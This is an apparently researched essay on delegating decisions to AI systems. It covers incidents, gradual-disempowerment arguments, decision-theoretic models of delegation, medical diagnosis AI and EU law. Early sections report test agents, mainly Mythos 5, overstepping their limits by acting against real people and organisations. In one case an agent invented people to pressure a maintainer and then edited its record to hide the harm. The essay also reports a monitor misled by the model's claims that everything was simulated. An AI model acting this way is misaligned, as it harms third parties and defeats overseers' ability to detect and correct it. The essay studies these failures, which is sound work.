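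On both tests, the harm would probably not have occurred, which would put Mythos 5 in the same group as the claims system that refuses complicated cases to close them quickly. But its training history suggests that its authority and aims were more closely connected than in that example. People wanted an agent they could leave alone with a job, one that would not give up or interrupt them, and this preference for delegation influenced what the model learned to do.

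Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the system knows, and biased reasoning blurs it. Mythos 5 may have held a false belief, which sounds like a mistake, but its drive to finish the task seems to have helped produce that belief. Better evidence did not reliably correct the belief, because Mythos 5 explained much of the evidence away. Anyone classifying the case has to decide whether a system that talks itself into an error has made an honest mistake, a question that courts and philosophers also find hard to answer about people.

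The researchers could not establish what the model believed in any of the cases. It admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that its answer would stay private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Interpretability tools detected faint signs of doubt that did not appear in its written reasoning, but Anthropic calls those results inconclusive and offers an innocent explanation for some of them.

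Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it, too, accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the researchers hid the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results. However, the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had described the harm in words. Overseers would benefit from reviewing an agent's actions both with and without its explanations.

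### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had a separate incident in the same month that was worse in some respects. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

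In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The finding of no concealment therefore applies only to the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, not to the model in general. The human maintainer, who knew enough to recognise bad code and had the power to refuse it, rejected the change.

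Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. They rewrote the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample they observed. Even when the summary contained a section with instructions not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

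Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would cause harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The replays were also simulations, and a model may behave differently if it detects this. Even so, the result matters to anyone who plans to test an agent by interviewing it. A housing office could ask its agent whether it may cut off a family without checking the tenancy agreement, get the right answer every time, and still learn little about what the agent does when it has a backlog to clear.

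AISI offers a simpler explanation of the motive: the agent was trying to complete its task, and deception was a way to do that. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI (2026) considers this relevant well beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. AISI is more cautious in its incident report about how often this happens, since the report describes a few events under unusual conditions, with some safeguards switched off.

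### From four failures to catastrophe

| Case | What people handed over | Did they understand the system? | Did anyone intend harm? | Would less authority have prevented it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Deciding who owed money | Yes | No, but officials ignored warnings | Yes | A court case, after four years |
| 2010 crash | Timing and pace of trades | Each program, but not the combination | One trader meant to mislead others; his role is disputed | Probably | A five-second automatic pause |
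| Replit | Changes to a live system | No | No | Yes, if it also removed access | A backup |
| Anthropic's tests | Choice of targets and methods | No | No person did; the models' aims are unclear | Probably, and so might better training | Mostly time limits, lost access or the model's own decision |

These cases are included because something went wrong and somebody investigated, so they cannot show how often delegation fails. The available counts don't show this either. After searching roughly 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training, Anthropic had found four incidents of this severity. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Neither count is a failure rate for a claims system or a trading desk, and neither includes the many systems that do their work better than the people they replaced.

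Four recoveries cannot show that people will always recover. If half of all such failures were irreversible, a random sample of four would still contain only reversible ones about one time in 16. The sample is also biased towards recovery, because an inquiry can happen only if institutions survive to conduct one.

Robodebt refutes the claim that a transparent method is a sufficient safeguard, and the 2010 crash refutes the claim that a system is safe if each of its parts is simple. One case is enough to refute a general claim, but a forecast of catastrophe needs far more evidence. In all four cases, the harm stayed within the limits of what people had delegated, and something outside the system could still undo at least the financial or technical part of it. A catastrophe would require that people delegate much more, that the courts, pauses and backups fail or come under the control of similar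 systems, and that the damage spreads before anyone reacts. None of the four cases tests those conditions, although Robodebt shows that an outside check can exist formally for years before it works.

There have probably also been more failures than are known. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and the first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed the break-in.

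## Can people lose control without any single failure?

Investigators could identify something that had gone wrong in Robodebt, the 2010 crash, the Replit deletion and the break-ins. Some researchers worry about passive loss of control across a whole civilisation, without any such failure. Every organisation would hand over decisions for good reasons, and every system would do its job about as well as expected, but people would still end up with little say over how their society runs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that growing AI capabilities pose a substantial risk of this even if no AI systems coordinate to seize power.

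### From better decisions to lost control

The shortest version of the argument is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which has five steps:

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems also make many decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations.
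4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human values.

An AI system can be "better" than a person because its decisions are wiser, or because it is cheaper or faster. A system that judges housing claims no better than an officer could still take over the officer's work if it costs a hundredth as much.

The third step assumes that AI systems manipulate people, so the argument again depends on the systems' aims. Without that step, the argument is about delegation alone and depends mostly on the fourth step. Counting decisions does not establish the fourth step, because a minister who makes a tiny share of her ministry's decisions may still control it if everyone else carries out her policy. AI Impacts lists a similar point as the main counterargument: people already own software that far outperforms them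 at its tasks and makes many decisions for them, but it does not seem to have disempowered them. Defenders of the argument have to explain why AI systems would be different.

### What institutions need people for

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they depended on people. If machines become the more competitive choice for nearly every role, these institutions can keep growing without looking after anyone.

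People who used to live on wages would have to live on savings, shares or payments from the state. They might be just as rich as before, but they would be less secure because, like pensioners today, they usually couldn't earn more if they lost what they had. They would depend more on the state to protect their property or support them.

The state would have less reason to serve its citizens' interests if AI replaced much of their work. A government that relies on taxing wages has reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. If its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, it would have little incentive to make sure that citizens are represented. It would also need fewer officials, so it would have less cause to worry that the staff of a benefits office would refuse an unjust order.

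Governments that rely on oil revenue are probably the closest existing comparison, and they support this argument only in part. Several pay their citizens generously and allow them little say in how they are governed. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government's source of income seems to influence its political institutions without determining them.

Culture affects whether people object to handing decisions to AI systems. If these systems produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their company, they may influence which decisions people consider normal to hand over. This would require no coercion, since people would choose each article or companion because they liked it.

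Kulveit and colleagues think these changes reinforce one another. Voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing people would have more money each year to spend on lobbying and persuasion. The same links could also work in people's favor, since citizens who still have money and votes can demand laws that protect both. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect the harmful effects to be stronger, and competition is the main candidate.

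### Why one careful organisation cannot stop it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could push people out of decision-making. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Managers who try to maintain oversight find that business moves too fast for them to follow. Replacing them with AI comes to seem inevitable, though nobody set out to give up authority.

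This can happen even if no company ever changes its mind. Suppose that companies run by AI grow at a rate of *a* a year and companies run by people at a rate of *h*. The ratio of AI-run to human-run output after *t* years is

starting ratio × [(1 + a) / (1 + h)]^t.

If AI-run companies start with 10 per cent of an industry and grow by 10 per cent a year while other companies grow by 5 per cent, their share reaches 31 per cent after 30 years, 53 per cent after 50 and 92 per cent after 100. If they grow by 25 per cent a year instead, they have more than half of the industry in about 13 years.

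After a century, the human-run companies in this example are more than a hundred times their original size and have lost only their share. That loss matters most where relative strength decides the outcome, as in war. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a modern army without AI would be outmatched, so a government could not remove AI from its forces without endangering the country.

Competitive pressure to delegate is weaker where one authority can set the same rule for everyone. If every company in an industry must keep human approval, none is at a disadvantage to the others, at least until foreign rivals enter the market. A benefits office has no rivals. Its ministry may press it to copy a cheaper neighbour, but the ministry could pay for slower human decisions indefinitely without going bankrupt.

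Delegation can also create the need for more delegation. Suppose tenants start using AI agents to write appeals, and the office receives fifty times as many. Officers cannot read them all, so the office buys a system that can. Landlords and lawyers then need similar systems to deal with the office. Hendrycks and colleagues call this self-reinforcing dependence. They expect it to end in "irreversible entanglement", in which people have lost the skills to take over and stopping the systems would cut off their livelihoods.

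### What 1.5 million conversations show

All of this concerns whole societies, where researchers have measured very little. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured something related in individuals in *Who's in Charge*, by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that does not express her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself. For example, a sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets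 how to steer by the stars is still just as able to live by her values.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from none to severe. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

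| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Users mostly caused this themselves by asking Claude who was in the right or exactly what to write to a partner, and then accepting the answer.

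With rates this low, small grading errors matter a great deal. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two thirds of the highest severe rate in the table. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that does not rule out such errors. Other errors make the measured rates too low. The screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a user who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

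They also looked for a trend across more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. But users choose which conversations to rate, so the sample may have changed over time. As models improve, users may complain less about simple failures, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

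People gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with disempowering potential than to conversations in general. Training models to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to score possible answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced disempowering replies by much.

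The study shows that some people let an AI assistant settle personal matters in ways they may regret. It does not show that society is losing control, and even a clear rise in the situational disempowerment it measures would not show that. If a system wrongly refuses a woman's housing claim, she may understand what happened, judge it by her own values and appeal, all without effect. She is not situationally disempowered, and if she never talks to Claude, she is not in the data. Software development scores low because it involves few personal values, yet companies such as Anthropic have handed a great deal of this work to AI. The study also covers only one company's product, does not follow people across conversations, and does not compare the assistant's effects with those of bad advice from friends.

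Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the study's four authors, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study suggests a link between the two ideas, though its data don't test it. People working with AI might express human values less well than people working alone but still outcompete them, so that important work drifts away from what people care about.

### Can people take the decisions back?

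The obvious objection is that delegation is revocable. An office can rehire its officers, and parliament can ban a system.

Revoking a delegation gets harder over time as experienced officers leave. A principal who reverses a decision only when letting it stand would do more harm than reversing it, as in the economists' model of contingent delegation, will therefore tolerate larger and larger mistakes.

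Hendrycks and colleagues compare this future to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without causing immense harm. But the comparison also supports their critics, because governments still control the grids their countries depend on. They set prices, order repairs and replace coal plants with wind farms. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an AI-run economy to be too complex for people to steer in this way, but the comparison does not support that forecast.

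A broader objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have repeatedly provoked conflict. People organise, countries adopt a technology at different speeds, and trends reverse. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

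Expectations can change the outcome too. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička argues that the prospect of very powerful AI could similarly cause a social upheaval before anyone builds it. The public is starting to hear about the gradual scenario, which CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) presented in October as perhaps the hardest to stop.

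Noticing the loss of control may not be enough to stop it, because resistance usually works when people have something to withhold. A strike by claims officers works because the office needs them, but it has little effect when a system pays claims without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, resistance will be easiest early, when the harm is still hard to see. The courts took four years to stop Robodebt, even though Australians had all their usual powers.

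Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which makes delegation harder to undo. Conflict could also speed up delegation, for instance if a government at war gives its weapons more autonomy. His criticism suggests that a smooth, unopposed loss of control is unlikely, but it doesn't settle who would be in control after the upheaval.

### Does the scenario need misalignment after all?

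In his 2025 post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned. A system that served people would presumably warn them that they were losing influence and return their authority when they asked. The people who run governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep control of systems that obeyed them. If they kept control while everyone else lost it, power would be concentrated among a few humans, which is a different danger. Davidson guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

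He also disputes that handing over decisions is bad in itself. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Handing them over might even increase people's effective control of their situation. Chin and colleagues similarly allow that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

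One reply is to ask whom the system serves. The housing office's system serves the office, so it might warn the head of the office that her staff are forgetting housing law, but it has no particular reason to warn the claimants. An institution also doesn't always serve the person nominally in charge. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it.

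The example of the king supports the argument less than it seems to, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed. Davidson asks why today's leaders would be more passive when they could simply change their AI systems' goals.

Competition is a partial answer, because it can lead people to give up control even when they understand the risk. A mayor whose AI adviser warns that the town is becoming too dependent on AI may agree but go ahead anyway, because the jobs would otherwise go to the next town. Some people may also knowingly accept a later loss of control for personal benefit. A company owner might settle for a lifetime of wealth even if she expects AI systems to control the company after her death.

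The same person can also want incompatible things. The users in the Claude study liked conversations that some of them may later have regretted. A system that follows its user's immediate wishes might withhold a warning she doesn't want to hear, but if it overrides those wishes for her own good, it is already steering her.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". In an interview with Wilbin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud argues that people could lose control even if every AI does exactly what its operators tell it. This scenario is compatible with alignment if the word means obedience to an operator, but it requires misalignment almost by definition if the word means doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. The 80,000 Hours problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* reports that people still disagree about how serious the problem is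 and how it relates to alignment.

If AI systems are obedient, Davidson seems right to object to the most extreme claim, that owners and rulers would lose power along with everyone else. Nobody has convincingly explained how that would happen. But most people are neither owners nor rulers, and a claimant with no income or influence gains little if a minister can still change the system.

Even if AI systems are misaligned in ways that people cannot detect, people would still give them authority because of competition. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. He cannot learn from interviews and references which applicants have his interests at heart. Delegation may be most dangerous in this case, because untrustworthy systems could gain power without seizing it.

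### Dependence and disempowerment

Arguments about gradual disempowerment often run together three outcomes that call for different evidence.

| Outcome | Can people influence what happens? | Is there a realistic way back? | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Yes, though doing without the system would be very costly | Yes | Many, including power grids |
| Reversible disempowerment | No, or hardly at all | Yes | Some, including people with Robodebt debts before the court case |
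| Irreversible disempowerment | No | No | None involving AI |

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. People might still survive and even prosper. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, separates this kind of loss from more violent ones. In his terms, AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only disenfranchisement is compatible with a comfortable life for everyone.

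There is least evidence for the step from reversible to irreversible disempowerment of a whole society. Clearly, organisations hand over decisions and competition encourages them to. Local losses of control have also happened, but outsiders, such as the court in the Robodebt case, could still end them. For the loss to be irreversible, voters, armies and foreign governments would also have to fail to end it, or depend on the same kind of systems. The lack of a precedent is only weak reassurance, because no society has delegated nearly that much.

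Researchers also have no agreed way to tell how far the process has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly. Each loss of human control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Once the concept is clearer, long-term studies or time-series forecasting methods might detect it earlier.

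Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and to look for the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. An office could test whether it can still decide claims without its AI system by turning the system off for a week, but nobody can run that test on a whole economy.

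## Which decisions should be handed over, and which kept?

People have to work out beforehand which decisions are safe to hand over to AI systems, because nobody can switch off a whole economy's systems for a week to see what happens. A system may not need to share people's values before they delegate to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that people routinely delegate to others who want something different. For example, they let a financial adviser invest their savings, even though she charges fees they would rather not pay, because she is good enough at investing to be worth the fees.

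The paper is about how much misalignment a principal should accept when she is unsure what the agent wants and how capable it is. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model knows both.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Whether delegation benefits the principal depends on three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth. Alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's. Reach is the range of decisions and options open to it.

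A claims system is accurate if it is good at judging which households qualify for support, and aligned if it aims to pay those households rather than, say, close files quickly. It might also have the reach to compare a claim with every tenancy record in the country, which no officer could do.

An agent's reach can justify delegation by itself. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob can open those three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and aims, and both leave a box shut if they expect to lose by opening it. Alice gains 0.67 per box on average and Bob gains 1.9, so she could pay him a fee of 1 per box to act for her and still come out ahead. But reach can also make outcomes worse, because an agent with access to very bad options may choose one of them.

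### Why delegating everything asks so much

Suppose that an agent has the same aims as its principal and differs only in what it believes. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it if and only if she totally trusts it. Let X be any quantity she cares about, such as the money that an action will bring in, and let t be any number. Total trust means that

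E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

In words, whenever she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must expect that too.

A single exception is enough to produce a decision that the head of the office should not delegate. Suppose that when the office's system estimates that a repayment plan will bring in at least £100, she expects only £80. If she lets the system choose between the plan and a certain £100, it will choose the plan in those cases, and she will get £80 on average. She would do better to take the certain £100 every time.

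Herrmann and colleagues then allow the aims to differ as well. Let u be the value that the principal puts on an outcome and v the value that the agent puts on it. She should delegate every decision only if, for any two actions a and b,

when E_principal[u(a) | the agent's beliefs and aims] > E_principal[u(b) | the agent's beliefs and aims],
then E_agent[v(a)] > E_agent[v(b)].

Once the principal knows exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer action a to action b whenever she does. If they rank even one pair of actions in opposite orders, the agent will choose the wrong one when those are its options. Delegating every decision therefore requires near-perfect alignment.

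The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims, that a wide range of actions is possible, and that both parties consistently choose what they expect to be best. Real AI systems are often inconsistent. Herrmann and colleagues regard the result as a lower limit on the difficulty, since opaque systems with unclear aims should be harder to trust than the ideal agents in the proof.

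Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. A forecaster always puts it at 60 or 40 per cent, but he is far too cautious, because it always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40. If the ticket costs between 40 and 60 cents, the principal gains by letting him decide. At any other price, she does no worse than if she decided herself.

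She and the forecaster may still disagree about particular tickets. He will not pay 90 cents for one even when he puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent. She would if she heard that forecast, because rain is certain whenever he gives it. She can still delegate the decision to him. Bad aims can also be harmless within a narrow task. A system biased towards closing files quickly would do little damage if it only sorted letters by language.

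However, the permission covers only the decisions she had in mind. An office may have good reason to delegate ordinary housing claims, but when the factory closes, the office's system starts making a different kind of decision, even though nobody has changed its instructions.

### A box worth −5, 3 or 8

Another example in the paper shows that accuracy can compensate for misalignment, but that a small amount of misalignment can cancel the benefit. Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The average is 2 and she gets nothing if she leaves the box shut, so on her own she always opens it.

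Expected loss is one way to measure a decision. It counts the 5 Alice loses when she opens a bad box and the 3 or 8 she misses when she leaves a good one shut. She makes only the first mistake, and she makes it a third of the time, so her expected loss is 5/3, or about 1.67.

Suppose an adviser who shares her values learns one amount that is not in the box. If he rules out −5, he opens it. If he rules out 3, the box holds −5 or 8, which averages 1.5, so he opens it. If he rules out 8, the box holds −5 or 3, which averages −1, so he leaves it shut. There are six equally likely combinations of what the box contains and what he rules out. In one he opens a box worth −5, and in another he misses a 3. His expected loss is (5 + 3)/6, or about 1.33, so Alice should let him decide.

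Bob, the adviser in the paper, has the same information but different values. Opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less. The expected loss from letting him decide is 1.75, so Alice should keep the decision.

| Who decides | Opens a box worth −5 | Leaves a good box shut | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 1 time in 3 | Never | 1.67 |
| An adviser who shares her values | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1.33 |
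| Bob, when opening is worth 4 more to him | 1 in 3 | Never | 1.67 |
| Bob, when opening is worth 3 less to him | Never | 1 in 3 | 1.83 |
| Bob, averaged over both | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1.75 |

When Bob is too keen, he opens every box, as Alice would have done without him, so his information is wasted. When he is too cautious, he avoids every bad box but also refuses some boxes worth 8.

Alice may not know which kind of adviser she has. If p is the probability that he shares her values, delegating pays when

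1.33p + 1.75(1 − p) ≤ 1.67,

which means that p must be at least 0.2. She should delegate even if she thinks the adviser is four times as likely to be Bob. The bar is so low because Bob does only slightly worse than she does, by about 0.08, while the good adviser does better by 0.33. If a bad adviser could do more damage than this, the bar would rise quickly.

### When one mistake is final

The cautious Bob has the worst expected loss in the table, but he is the only one who never opens a box worth −5. Suppose opening such a box ruins Alice, so she can never open another. If she faces ten boxes and always opens them, her chance of avoiding ruin is (2/3)^10, or about 2 per cent. With the adviser who shares her values but treats the loss as an ordinary −5, it is (5/6)^10, or 16 per cent, and with the cautious Bob it is 100 per cent.

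A defender of averages can reply that −5 was the wrong value for ruin. If ruin is worth −500, Alice will leave every box shut when she decides alone, and an adviser who shares her values will open one only when he has ruled out the −500. The calculation then gives sensible advice. This is right in principle, and Herrmann and colleagues' method allows her to use −500.

Anyone deciding whether to hand over a decision needs to know how much harm a disaster would do and how often one would occur, but a system's good record is little evidence of either. If a system has made 3,000 decisions without a disaster, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000 (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). If a disaster does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, that rate adds the equivalent of ten ordinary mistakes to each decision, on average. The record cannot rule this out, however few ordinary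 mistakes it contains.

For smaller decisions, a principal can learn whether to delegate by trying it. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal repeatedly chose between deciding herself and delegating, and learned from the results. She moved towards the best policy in a range of set-ups. But they note that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise. A government can't learn from a mistaken nuclear launch the way an office can learn from a month of badly sorted letters.

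### What refusing costs

Keeping a decision also has a downside, because a person then has to make it. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together on a diagnosis like a panel of doctors. The company announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

The test imitates how a doctor gathers evidence. As *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains, the doctor or AI begins with a short summary of a case and has to ask for everything else. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the findings and reveals them only when specifically asked. The scoring covers both the diagnosis and the cost of visits and tests.

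The cases included 304 very hard ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

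At face value, a hospital that left 100 of the hardest cases to such a physician would miss 64 diagnoses, compared with 17 if it used the system. Refusing to delegate would therefore leave 47 more patients without a correct diagnosis, or 33 more per 100 in the emergency cases.

Real hospitals would probably lose less than this by refusing. The patients were simulated, and the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital can send a baffling case to specialists. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) makes the same point about specialists working together. The study also didn't measure whether anyone received better treatment or lived longer. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but gives no start date. Even if half of the gap disappeared in practice, though, refusing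 would mean more than 20 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 of the hardest cases.

The hospital could try to avoid this drawback by letting the system propose a diagnosis and giving a doctor the final word. If the system is right 83 per cent of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its mistakes improves the results only when she overturns fewer than about one in ten of its correct diagnoses. That would be difficult for a doctor who is right 36 per cent of the time on her own. It might be better to ask her for something more specific, such as ordering a test whose result would differ if the system were wrong.

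Medicine also complicates the argument that people should keep every decision that can't be reversed, such as whether to operate. An unnecessary operation can kill a patient, but so can a missed cancer, and a miss is more likely if the decision is left to a doctor who is less accurate than the AI system. When both kinds of mistake are final, that is a reason to check the decision more carefully, but it doesn't settle who should make it.

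### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers oppose giving AI systems full autonomy, however accurate the systems become. In a 2025 position paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues ranked AI systems by how much control a user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which of several tools to use, or whether to continue a task. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, so it may no longer be confined to the actions its developers planned for. Mitchell and her colleagues argued that risks to people increase at each level, and that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

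*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites that finding and reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition. On its three-level scale, a system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people set, one at the middle level can also adapt to changes around it, and one at the highest level can develop its own objectives. The paper defines "fully autonomous" as the highest level without responsible human oversight, and it does not object to the other levels as such.

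Most of their twelve arguments concern misaligned values, such as deception and the prejudices that systems absorb from training data. One argument is that a system could threaten humanity's existence if it replaced the goal people gave it with a harmful one. They also reject the idea that the limit should someday expire, as did Weizenbaum, who would have refused computers certain decisions however well they performed.

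Herrmann and colleagues' results support part of this. An agent that may take on any problem and use any means comes close to receiving every decision, and handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. But the results do not support a permanent ban, because this requirement would be met if someone built a sufficiently aligned agent and could recognise that it was one. Evidence that current systems deceive people is a good reason not to give them this freedom now, but it can't show that no later system should have it.

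The definitions also miss some of the worst harms, because how much a system can do for itself is separate from how much harm its decisions can do. The benefits office's system never develops an objective or writes any code. It refuses claims under rules that somebody gave it, so a ban on full autonomy would not cover it, even in its final year, when no officer reads the refusals. Adewumi and colleagues partly recognise the problem, since they consider a lethal weapon at the middle level enough of a threat to humanity if nobody responsible oversees it.

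They also depend heavily on "responsible human oversight" as the alternative. An officer with 18 seconds per file can provide little oversight, so a rule of this kind needs to specify what the overseer must be able to do.

### Dividing a decision

An office can hand over part of a decision and keep the rest. New Zealand's accident insurer, for example, planned to let its system accept claims but not refuse them, with an officer deciding the others.

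The office would still save most of the officers' reading time. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive, each file takes six minutes to read, and the system pays 790 of the claims. The officers would need 21 hours to read the remaining 210 files, compared with 100 hours to read all 1,000.

To keep the officers from becoming suspicious of every claim they see, the office could add 90 unmarked, randomly chosen claims that the system would have paid. The officers would then have 300 files to read, which would take 30 hours. They would know that many of the files were sound, and their decisions on the extra 90 would show how often the system was about to pay the wrong people.

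This arrangement relies on one of the two possible mistakes doing less harm than the other. It would work less well for a decision such as whether to take a child into care, because a mistake in either direction can be terrible.

### Article 22

Governments have already reserved some decisions for people, at least in law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers only decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as a refusal of housing support. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, concerns how people oversee a system, not whether it may decide alone.

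The right has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if she has explicitly consented. In either case she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The third exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law contains suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore allow a benefits office to refuse claims automatically.

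The article applies regardless of intent. A woman whose claim the system refused need not show that an official wished her harm or that the system had learned a bad goal. Because the article is a limit on authority, it does not stop an official from maliciously refusing the same claim by hand. Other laws have to deal with that.

Article 22 is binding law. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much public bodies can be fined.

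Its weak point is the word "solely". In the second year, when officers approve proposals in batches of two hundred, the office could still say that a person makes every decision. European data protection authorities say that token approval doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. In the economists' terms, the court considered who had real authority, not only who had formal authority. The same reasoning could apply to a system whose proposals officers approve without reading them.

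### Nuclear weapons

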